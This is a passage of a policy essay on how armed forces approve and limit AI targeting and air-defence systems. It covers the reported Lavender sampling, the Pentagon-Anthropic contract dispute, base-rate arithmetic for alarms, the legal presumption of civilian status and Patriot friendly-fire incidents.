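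The official's statement is compatible with the new text. Software could detect a convoy, request another satellite image and add the convoy to a list before any analyst asked for anything, and a commander would still decide whether to strike. But the change affects how officials should write limits. A rule that analysts may search only in the northern sector does not restrict a search that no analyst started, so the software itself would have to block requests for images from outside the sector.

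The revision does not close the gap, because doctrine guides how staff work and does not approve particular programs. Its changes can still spread through the services' own manuals. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) describes a revised Air Force targeting publication that adopts updates from the joint one, including 50 changed definitions, and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm. It is unclear whether those updates come from the April version.

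### Lavender and its sample

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system, shows what can happen when an armed force bases a general approval on a sample. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

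About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked names by hand. They found that Lavender was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in about 90% of cases, and the army then authorised its general use. After that, officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name. One said that checking a name took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

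The Israeli military denies this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the further restrictions in the military's orders. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct because the military has not published the software or any record of such a check.

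If the officers are right, the sample gave a fairly good estimate of the accuracy of the list it came from. If 270 of 300 sampled names were correct, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct names on the whole list would be about 86% to 93%. But a 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 would still mean that the software had wrongly linked 3,700 people to Hamas.

The accuracy measured in a sample from one list may not hold for the next if staff produce it differently. One officer said that the number of names depended on where the army set the threshold. Suppose a first list has 10,000 names and is 90% correct. Commanders want more targets, so staff lower the threshold and add 10,000 lower-scoring names, of which 70% are correct. The combined list is 80% correct and has 4,000 wrong names instead of 1,000. The software and the theatre are unchanged, but the original sample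 included none of the added names.

Moving the system to another region could be worse, even if it recognised fighters exactly as well as before:

share of names that are correct = fighters marked ÷ (fighters marked + civilians marked)

In a hypothetical region with 20,000 fighters and 980,000 civilians, the software marks 60% of the fighters, or 12,000, and about 1,330 civilians, so 90% of the people it marks are fighters. A second region has the same total population but only 2,000 fighters. With the same error rates, the software marks 1,200 fighters and about 1,360 civilians there, so only 47% of the people it marks are fighters. A random sample from the first region would not reveal this drop.

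The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They reportedly looked for a link to Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers as well as fighters. Such a link does not by itself make a person a lawful target. The checkers may also have relied on the same intelligence as the software, and so could have repeated some of its mistakes.

A sample like this could reasonably support using the list as a source of leads until staff draw the next sample, provided the score, definition and data stay the same. The sample cannot replace a check on each person, because the law of armed conflict requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If the Israeli military's account is right, its analysts used the system in roughly this way and the independent check was the main safeguard. An approval would then need to specify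 which sources the analyst must consult, because otherwise a 20-second glance could count as human review just as a two-hour investigation would.

### Proposals to close the gap

In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would have extended Pentagon guidelines to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the provision, which covers planning, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending engagements. It would clearly cover Maven, but it might also cover an AI weather forecast used to decide which night aircraft fly. Because the provision concerns guidelines, the Pentagon could comply without requiring anyone to approve a program for a specific theatre. It is unclear whether the wording survived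 in the final bill.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the provision would be a "big change". In ordinary planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work, but it is almost impossible to follow how AI reaches a recommendation. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also wants Congress to oversee this software but doubts that officials would loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

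The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University would give more of the decision to commanders. Its April 2025 paper, *AI for Military Decision Making*, recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context staff may use decision-support software. It also recommends that they prepare their forces to adjust the software's settings as conditions and their tolerance of risk change.

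CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software that estimates how far a truck can drive in an hour should work in most theatres, given good maps. Software that predicts where the driver will go depends on data about how people behave, which are scarcer and vary more from place to place. A commander could therefore permit the distance estimates throughout a campaign but restrict the predictions about drivers to places where analysts have checked them.

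The weakness of this recommendation is that the commander who needs targets also sets the limits on the software that finds them. Commanders know local conditions better than a distant ministry, so a higher authority could set the outer limits and let them choose narrower ones. A later paper, CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, recommends using AI tools in command centres during real operations so that staff and engineers can learn from them. That is a sensible way to gather evidence for supply planning, but in target selection much of the harm from mistakes would fall on people near the target.

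In July 2026, CSIS proposed treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. Its wider definition would cover any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that directs forces. CSIS sees no reason to apply the definition only to the drone when other software picks the target and assigns the drone to it. It points to Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides and a program called Delta connects the Ukrainian drones.

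This definition might still exclude Maven. If a person approves every strike, the software does not engage anything without further intervention. But CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a program that only suggests where to point a camera. Officials might have to review a handful of systems or hundreds, depending on which statement they followed.

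Tan prefers a modest update but agrees with part of the CSIS diagnosis, that autonomy may come to lie more in a network than in any single weapon. A more practical objection is that senior review suits a missile that changes every few years better than software that changes every month. Requiring the three top officials to approve every planning tool would also leave them less time to review weapons.

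Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive so that one named person is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, and operators review every such target at each stage. They would also require lawyers to review the software as a means or method of warfare. This would cover Maven without sending every program to the three officials, and the lawyers could record in their review which theatre they had in mind.

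### "Any lawful use"

These proposals assume that the state sets the limits, but the company that makes a general-purpose model may want to set some too. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he also called for models "free from usage policy constraints". Under such a clause, a supplier cannot contractually forbid a use that the law permits.

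An approving authority can still forbid lawful uses it considers unreliable, such as ranking targets in a city where nobody has tested the model. But under the clause, any limits beyond the law have to be set in the armed forces' own approvals, which are least developed for decision-support software.

Anthropic already allowed the Pentagon more uses of Claude than it allowed commercial customers, including some offensive cyber operations. During negotiations that began in autumn 2025, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Neither, on its face, would prevent staff from using Claude to suggest targets for a person to approve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any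 other frontier model inside autonomous weapons.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its products, and the company refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the products from its systems within 180 days.

The government's best argument is about accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception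 to one of its limits. A commander in that position would also need approval from a company that answers to neither the president nor Congress. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail. This appeal to evidence is Anthropic's best argument. A developer who warns that a model is not reliable enough to control a weapon is doing much the same as an engineer who declares an operational design domain. The argument supports the limit on autonomous warfare better than the one on surveillance, because the company's case on surveillance rests partly on its view that existing law was not written for what AI can do. That is a question of public policy, on which test results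 give a developer no special authority, though it can still decline the business.

The two arguments could be reconciled if the developer disclosed what it tested and where the model failed, and the approving authority used those findings to set its own limits. A commander would need permission only from a military superior to exceed those limits. This would preserve the developer's technical warning, but it would not satisfy a company that refuses on principle to support a particular use.

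### Where the courts stand

Two federal courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused a procurement law meant to guard against sabotage. It found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down, so its limits on the model's use were only contractual. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

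On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon under a separate supply-chain law from 2018. The majority found "ample support" for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At the hearing in May, two judges stressed that AI models are unpredictable (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic's lawyer argued that if the Pentagon feared hidden limits in future models, it could decline to buy them (Courthouse News).

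On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

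A final win for Anthropic would not give suppliers a right to limit military operations. Even the California court treated the Pentagon as free to choose another company. The White House memorandum of June also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

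Wei and Shu propose asking whether a mission that uses a military AI system could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. They suggest making models easy to replace, but a replacement also needs testing. If engineers replaced the language model in a targeting program, every approval that named the old version would stop matching the software, in all theatres. The 180 days in the March order would be a short time to test a new model on data from every theatre.

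## What a commander may assume

A crew can check its software version in a minute, but other conditions an approval depends on are harder to check, and the commander has to assume some of them. For example, the commander may have to assume that the enemy still flies the types of drone described in the test report, or that nobody has moved into an empty farmhouse under the interceptors' flight area. The test evidence applies only while these operating assumptions hold.

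An assumption is a statement that the crew will act on without proof or a range, such as "No civilian aircraft will enter before 10:00." It differs from a fact, which somebody has established, such as "Air traffic control closed the airspace at 06:00", and from an estimate, which has a range, such as "Between one and three of every 1,000 tracked objects are hostile." An order, such as "Switch to manual mode if the airspace reopens", can't be true or false.

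People sometimes confuse estimates with assumptions. A staff officer who copies "between one and three" into a plan as "two" has turned an estimate into an assumption. Orders can also contain unstated assumptions. For example, "Engage any drone inside the fence" is based on the assumption that no friendly drone will fly there.

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), staff make assumptions to fill gaps in their knowledge. A valid assumption is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. It must not ignore a critical problem, for instance by leaving out something the enemy can do. If it proves false, the staff have to plan a "branch", an alternative course for the operation. NATO wrote these tests for whole campaigns, but they also suit one machine at one base. For example, a crew that can telephone air traffic control does not need to assume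 that the airspace is closed, and should call to check.

### Who can check what

The table sorts the airbase system's assumptions by subject.

| Subject | Example | Who can check it | How fast it can change | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Few large birds cross the base | The crew, with weather and bird forecasts | Hours for weather, weeks for migration | More false alarms |
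| Civilians | Nobody is under the flight area | Patrols and local officials | Minutes | A wrong launch or falling debris kills someone |
| Enemy behaviour | Attackers use the five drone types in the test report | Intelligence staff, and engineers who examine wreckage | One night | The system misses drones or chases decoys |
| Sensors and communications | The cameras are aligned and the abort signal arrives in time | The crew and technicians | Seconds | The operator sees a wrong picture or cannot stop a launch |
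| The model | Its error rates match the test report | Engineers with labelled data | At any update, or when any condition above changes | Errors that the crew may not notice |
| Operators | One trained, rested person is watching | The unit commander | Within a shift | Nobody stops a mistake |

A commander can inspect the cameras and check whether the operator is awake, but nobody at the base can inspect the model's error rates in the same way. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a hypothetical month-long operation in which autonomous drones kill several civilians because the model misclassifies people wearing a pattern found on the region's traditional clothing when it is viewed from one particular angle. The testers had included local clothing, but not that angle. Several platoons have similar incidents. A platoon that knew only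 of its own would probably call it an accident, and only somebody who read all the reports could recognise a fault in the model.

A run of good results can mislead a unit. Devitt (2022) describes a medical model trained on scans of Covid patients, some standing and some lying down. The patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict serious illness from whether a patient was lying down. A military model could similarly perform well for weeks by relying on an incidental pattern, and its users would have no warning before the pattern stopped holding.

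Assumptions about civilians can go out of date within minutes, and American commanders now have fewer specialists to check them. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Hegseth abolished the "civilian environment teams", which helped commanders understand the civilian population around an operation. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that the US military had killed hundreds of noncombatants since it made deep cuts to its programme for reducing civilian harm, and that the Pentagon might partly restore the programme. This does not prove that the cuts caused the deaths. However, a commander who could once have asked a specialist whether a market had reopened may now have to guess from drone video.

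### The same alarm at two bases

Manual mode is the second commander's best remaining option at the airport base. Whether it is sensible depends on how often the alarms that prompt the operator to launch are correct.

Suppose the system detects 95% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 2% of harmless objects. These figures are invented, and the 2% is higher than the bound from the 300 clean test runs because the system raises an alarm on weaker evidence than it needs for an automatic launch. Suppose also that the desert base now comes under frequent attack, so that 1 tracked object in 10 is hostile. At the airport base, only 1 in 1,000 is. For 10,000 tracked objects at each base, the calculation goes like this:

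| Step | Desert base | Airport base |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones | 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 | 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 |
| Correct alarms | 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 |
| Harmless objects | 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 | 10,000 − 10 = 9,990 |
| False alarms | 9,000 × 0.02 = 180 | 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8 |
| All alarms | 950 + 180 = 1,130 | 9.5 + 199.8 = 209.3 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 950 ÷ 1,130 ≈ 84% | 9.5 ÷ 209.3 ≈ 4.5% |

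The two bases have identical error rates and nearly the same number of false alarms, but hardly any real drones appear at the airport, so a larger share of the alarms there are false. The same effect lowered the share of correct names in the region with few fighters.

An officer can get the same answer on the back of an envelope by working with ratios:

correct alarms ÷ false alarms = (hostile objects ÷ harmless objects) × (0.95 ÷ 0.02)

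At both bases, the system is 47.5 times as likely to raise an alarm for a hostile drone as for a harmless object. In the desert there is 1 hostile drone for every 9 harmless objects, so there are about 5.3 correct alarms for each false one. At the airport there is 1 for every 999, which gives about 21 false alarms for each correct one. Half the alarms are correct when there is 1 hostile drone for every 47.5 harmless objects. A commander who can estimate whether hostile drones are more or less common than that at the base can tell whether an alarm is more likely to be correct or false.

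At the airport, detecting every hostile drone instead of 95% would raise the share of correct alarms only from 4.5% to 4.8%. To match the 84% in the desert, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 5,550.

Headquarters could therefore approve manual mode in the desert on the assumption that an alarm usually means a drone attack, but not let the airport crew assume the same. If the airport crew launched an interceptor for every alarm, about 21 of every 22 would be fired at something harmless.

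The system could still be useful at the airport as a warning device. Of 10,000 objects, it would flag about 209 for somebody to check through a camera. The objects it does not flag are also less likely to be hostile there. About 1 in 20,000 is a hostile drone, compared with about 1 in 180 in the desert. An approval for the airport might therefore allow the crew to use alarms to decide where to look, but require separate identification before any launch.

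### What the law permits

The law of armed conflict limits what a commander may assume in three ways, but it does not set a percentage of correct alarms that makes an attack lawful.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives. They must also choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian losses, and stop an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The ICRC also lists these duties as customary law, which can bind states outside the Protocol, including the United States. The American government does not accept everything on the ICRC's list, but its Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets.

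An assumption cannot replace a check that the crew could feasibly make. "Feasible" means roughly what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An operator who has a working camera and forty seconds before a drone arrives should check the camera. If there are only four seconds and it is foggy, the operator may be able to check less.

The law also presumes civilian status in cases of doubt. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) does the same for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on the Articles of War blog at the US Military Academy, law professor Michael Schmitt argues that customary law contains the same presumption.

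The 2015 edition of the US Department of Defense Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any legal presumption of civilian status. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts recall in an Articles of War post that the department was concerned a presumption could increase the risk to civilians and undermine respect for the law. The department reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

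The revised manual still lets commanders attack when they have some doubt, as long as they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions. They need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective and may not attack on "mere speculation".

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former Army intelligence officer, complains in Articles of War that the manual does not specify how much information a commander needs to overcome the presumption. Good faith normally describes an honest state of mind, whereas reasonableness depends on whether another competent commander could have reached the same decision. A commander might honestly believe an alarm that no reasonable officer would have acted on, and the manual's wording does not make clear whether that is a violation. Nasu and Watts object to calling the rule a presumption and point out that a footnote in the manual qualifies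 it. Schmitt welcomes the change and thinks well-trained officers already work roughly this way.

Commanders' decisions are judged by what they could reasonably have known at the time. In 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a person in the attacker's circumstances, with the information available, could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. Schmitt argues that the acceptable level of doubt depends on the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law. American counterterrorism strikes, for example, have required "near certainty".

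On this approach, the 84% figure does not automatically justify a launch in the desert, nor does the 4.5% figure rule one out at the airport, because the commander may also know how the flagged object is behaving, such as whether it is diving at a fuel depot or hovering 2 km away. But an airport commander who had only the alarm would know that the odds were about 21 to 1 against the alarm being correct. It is hard to see how a reasonable commander could treat that as enough to launch, particularly if the object might be a light aircraft with four people on board.

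It is harder to say what counts as "available" when headquarters has the test report and the commander does not. I think a commander may rely on headquarters for things only headquarters can check, mainly the error rates, unless there is a reason to doubt them. The commander may not rely on headquarters for what the crew can see from the base. If headquarters knew of the 2% false alarm rate and never passed it on, it would bear much of the fault for a wrong launch. Devitt similarly argues that people escape moral blame if others misinformed them, but not if they kept themselves from finding out, so a commander who leaves the test report unopened has a poor excuse.

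Commanders still have a duty to verify targets after a system is approved. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, stress that this duty remains whatever technology commanders use. In Articles of War, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask but do not answer how far commanders can question information from private companies, such as satellite images or the output of commercial software. A commander cannot audit a satellite company during an operation, but can usually find out when an image was taken and whether any other source supports it.

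### "Everyone left is a fighter"

Even after the army tells everyone to leave a district and nearly all of them do, most of the people still there may be civilians, so a commander cannot assume that anyone who stayed belongs to the enemy. Suppose 50,000 civilians lived in the district, 97% of them left and 500 fighters stayed behind. The 1,500 remaining civilians would be three out of every four people there. Many of them may be too old or ill to travel, or looking after someone who is.

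The assumption that anyone who ignores a warning is not a civilian is also wrong in law. Warning civilians before an attack is a precaution the attacker must take where circumstances permit, and a civilian who ignores the warning is still a civilian. If staff made this assumption a rule in a targeting program, they would reverse the presumption of civilian status for everyone in the district.

A commander can reasonably assume that fewer civilians are present than before if there is recent evidence for it, such as counts of people leaving, continuous video of the roads, or reports from aid workers who know who stayed. This evidence helps only to estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. Identifying someone as a fighter requires information about that person. The assumption should expire within hours unless somebody is still watching the roads, because people may return for food or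 livestock.

### "It was accurate last month"

The share of alarms that are correct can fall sharply even if the software and its error rates stay the same. If attacks on the desert base became rarer and the share of hostile objects fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, 10,000 tracked objects would produce 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. About 32% of alarms would then be correct, down from 84%. A crew that had learned to trust the alarms when attacks were frequent would be wrong to trust them as much after attacks became rarer.

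Users can also change a system's accuracy by changing how they use it. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, officers use a chatbot to analyse targets. It does well in tests and in earlier deployments, but officers under pressure start to phrase their requests urgently. The model's outputs then shift towards speed and become less accurate, which the engineers had not expected. After a month, an outside report finds that many of the approved targets were civilians.

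The evidence for this assumption has to be recent and local. Staff could sample the past week's alarms and use other sources to identify each object. That would reveal false alarms but not missed drones, because a missed drone leaves no alarm to check. To measure misses, the base has to fly friendly drones past the system and count how many it detects.

The result should expire at once if anybody updates the software, moves a sensor or adds a data source, or if the mix of objects in the sky changes noticeably. Otherwise it should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after a week during heavy fighting or a month in a quiet period. The Cove suggests that units flag a recommended target if the model was recently updated, comes from a partner or was trained on data of unknown origin. The flag would not stop a strike, but it would require more documentation and could trigger a later review. Flagging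 targets might prevent the second mistake more often than the first.

### "The operator will catch it"

An operator who checks alarms helps, but how much depends on how many alarms are false to begin with. Suppose the operator rejects nine in ten false alarms but also dismisses one in ten real drones. For the same 10,000 objects, the desert crew would make about 855 correct launches and 18 wrong ones, so 98% would be correct. The airport crew would make between 8 and 9 correct launches and 20 wrong ones, so about 70% would still go after something harmless.

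That operator may be better than most. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, a habit known as automation bias. At a base where 21 alarms in 22 are false, the danger may instead be that a tired operator starts dismissing alarms without looking.

Devitt argues that people bear moral responsibility for a decision only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to decide for themselves. These conditions are also a good test of whether an operator is a real check on the system. An operator who sees only a red square labelled "drone" has no independent way to tell if the label is wrong. An abort button is no use if the interceptor hits its target before anyone can press it. And if the crew expect a reprimand for every missed drone but none for a wasted interceptor, they will rarely overrule the system. The Cove proposes that the legal officer ask whether the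 target can be identified as lawful from evidence independent of the AI. It also proposes that a second person approve riskier strikes, but that person will probably add little if they look at the same screen.

Evidence of how many wrong alarms an operator catches should come from trials in which testers secretly insert them at a realistic pace and late in a shift. The result applies to similar operators with the same screen, workload and time to decide. It stops applying during a shift if the operator has been on watch for longer than in the trials or if alarms arrive faster. Testers need to repeat the trials when engineers redesign the display.

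### "The enemy hasn't adapted"

The assumption that the enemy will not adapt fails NATO's test because it assumes away a critical problem. A commander can assume something narrower, for instance that, as of yesterday's intelligence summary, the enemy had used only the drone types and decoys listed in the test report.

Kwik points out that an attacker has an advantage because it needs to find only one weakness, which may be one the defenders don't know about and so can't fix. The system's log is also poor evidence, because a successful trick may leave no trace in it. Ten nights without an alarm might mean that the attacks have stopped, or that the drones are now coming along the riverbed, where the radar misses them.

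Better evidence comes from outside the system. Lookouts may hear drones that the radar did not track, a neighbouring base may report a new type of drone, and engineers may find an unfamiliar part in the wreckage. The base can also ask its own pilots to try to fly a drone past the system.

In active fighting, this assumption should probably last no more than a day. It should also end immediately after any hit that the system failed to warn of, any object the crew cannot explain, or any credible report of a new tactic nearby. If nobody has looked for adaptation, no evidence supports the assumption and the commander should not rely on it.

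### Who may change an assumption

There is a strong case for letting only the higher authority set assumptions. It holds the full test data, which a base commander may never see, and it receives reports from every unit. In Kwik's clothing example, headquarters could warn all the platoons after the second or third incident. Common assumptions also keep two neighbouring bases from treating the same airliner differently. Headquarters is also a little less tempted to decide that a condition holds because the unit badly needs the system that night.

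The use of an approved system can also expand without anyone deciding that it should. Assaad and Dorsey cite Project Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and came to be used for targeting after operators experimented with it. Each step may have seemed sensible at the time. This kind of expansion is hard to stop if any unit may revise the assumptions.

The argument for letting local commanders depart from headquarters' assumptions is that they have more current information. Headquarters may have assumed in June that an area held few civilians, while a patrol that returned this morning saw forty families there. Headquarters cannot update every base's assumptions every hour, and communications fail. The legal duty to verify targets falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, so a commander who knows that an assumption is false cannot excuse relying on it by saying that headquarters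 wrote it. An older edition of American joint planning doctrine took a middle position. Subordinate commanders were to treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true unless they had proof to the contrary, but were supposed to challenge any that seemed unrealistic.

A reasonable division of authority would let the local commander tighten an assumption at any time, but loosen one only within bounds the approving authority has stated in advance. This is analysis, not an existing rule. For American forces, the arrangement would have to fit within the commander's duty to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval.

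The bounds have to lie inside what the engineers tested. Headquarters can set the normal limit some way below the tested maximum and let the commander use part of that margin. For the desert base, the invented arrangement might look like this:

| Assumption | Normal limit | How far the commander may loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Below 12 m/s | To 14 m/s while an attack is under way, because the tests went up to 15 m/s |
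| Operator's alertness | Four hours on watch | To five hours if a relief is delayed, because the trials lasted six |
| Closed airspace | Air traffic control confirmed it within the past hour | Not at all |
| Enemy drones | The five types in the test report | Not at all; the crew reports any new type |

It makes sense to give the commander more discretion where the unit that takes the risk also bears most of the consequences. If the commander allows the system to be used in too much wind, the interceptor will probably miss and the base will suffer. But a mistake about the airspace would harm the passengers of an aircraft, who had no say in the decision.

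Tightening restrictions on the system can also do harm. A commander who switches it off because of a doubtful report may leave 2,000 people undefended, so headquarters should hear about it quickly and at least send help or correct the report. The commander should not need permission first, because waiting for it would mean using the system on an assumption the commander believes to be false.

Some changes are tighter in one respect and looser in another. Suppose the crew can set the system to require stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, which cuts false alarms from 2% to 0.5% but lowers detection from 95% to 80%. In the desert, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 84% to about 95%, but the system would miss 200 of every 1,000 hostile drones instead of 50. Such a setting changes the model's tested performance, so headquarters should lock it, or at least approve a few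 positions that the engineers have tested.

The second commander, at the airport base, could add restrictions from the first day but could relax very few at first, because the tests cover so few of the conditions there. The commander could relax more only as the engineers did more testing.

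## When operating assumptions failed

The airbase system is invented, but it resembles the US Army's Patriot, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can launch interceptors automatically. Patriot entered service in the 1980s to defend against aircraft, and engineers later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles. During two wars with Iraq, 31 people on Patriot's own side died in three incidents. In each incident, assumptions about how Patriot would be used or about its surroundings were false.

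### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

Patriot's designers expected a battery to spend only a few hours in one place before it moved on and restarted its computer. In the 1991 Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia stayed where it was and ran for more than 100 hours without a restart. The computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored a tenth as a binary number that was very slightly wrong, so the error grew with every count:

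error after 100 hours = 100 × 36,000 counts × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

An Iraqi Scud missile travels more than 500 metres in that time. The radar therefore looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky, and the battery did not fire. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch. The patch got little priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1992 that a few days before the strike, the Patriot project office had warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how long that was. The patch reached Dhahran the day after the strike. An instruction to restart the computer every eight hours would have kept the error below 0.03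 seconds.

### A Tornado over Kuwait, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members.

Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Hawley adds that Patriot operates much lower, where the traffic is heavier and harder to identify. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Scuds in 1991.

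The 2003 war did not bring the heavy missile attacks that would have justified so much automation. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights in 30 days. The operators had learned to trust software designed for a very different mix of missiles and friendly aircraft.

Several more specific assumptions also failed that night. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry:

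- **Classification:** Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- **Identification:** Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's did not answer, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.
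- **Communications:** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Routes:** The Tornado followed the published procedure for returning to base, but the planners had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach.

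An accident could become likely even if each fault was rare. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 flight in 1,000 looks like an anti-radiation missile, 1 aircraft in 20 fails to identify itself, the two are independent, and crews fire whenever both happen. Crews would then wrongly fire on 1 flight in 20,000, or about two in 41,000 flights.

The crew fired in what US Central Command called "perceived self-defense", in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement (DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British board criticised the rules as not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. It also found that the crew had trained mainly on generic threats rather than on Iraqi threats or false alarms.

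How much the crew could have done depends partly on how long they had, and accounts differ. The British inquiry gives about one minute and concludes that, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, which would have left them little choice but to trust the screen.

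People above the battery had much more time. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but Hawley found that this information never reached crew training or operating procedures, so crews could not reasonably have known about the weakness.

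After the accident, the commander of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircrew test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers make the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every kind of failure. Patriot commanders had to change their procedures much sooner, during the war.

### The precaution that failed

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units left their systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A battery could track a target but could not fire until somebody brought a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement. This precaution would work only if the person ordering a launcher to "ready" remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode.

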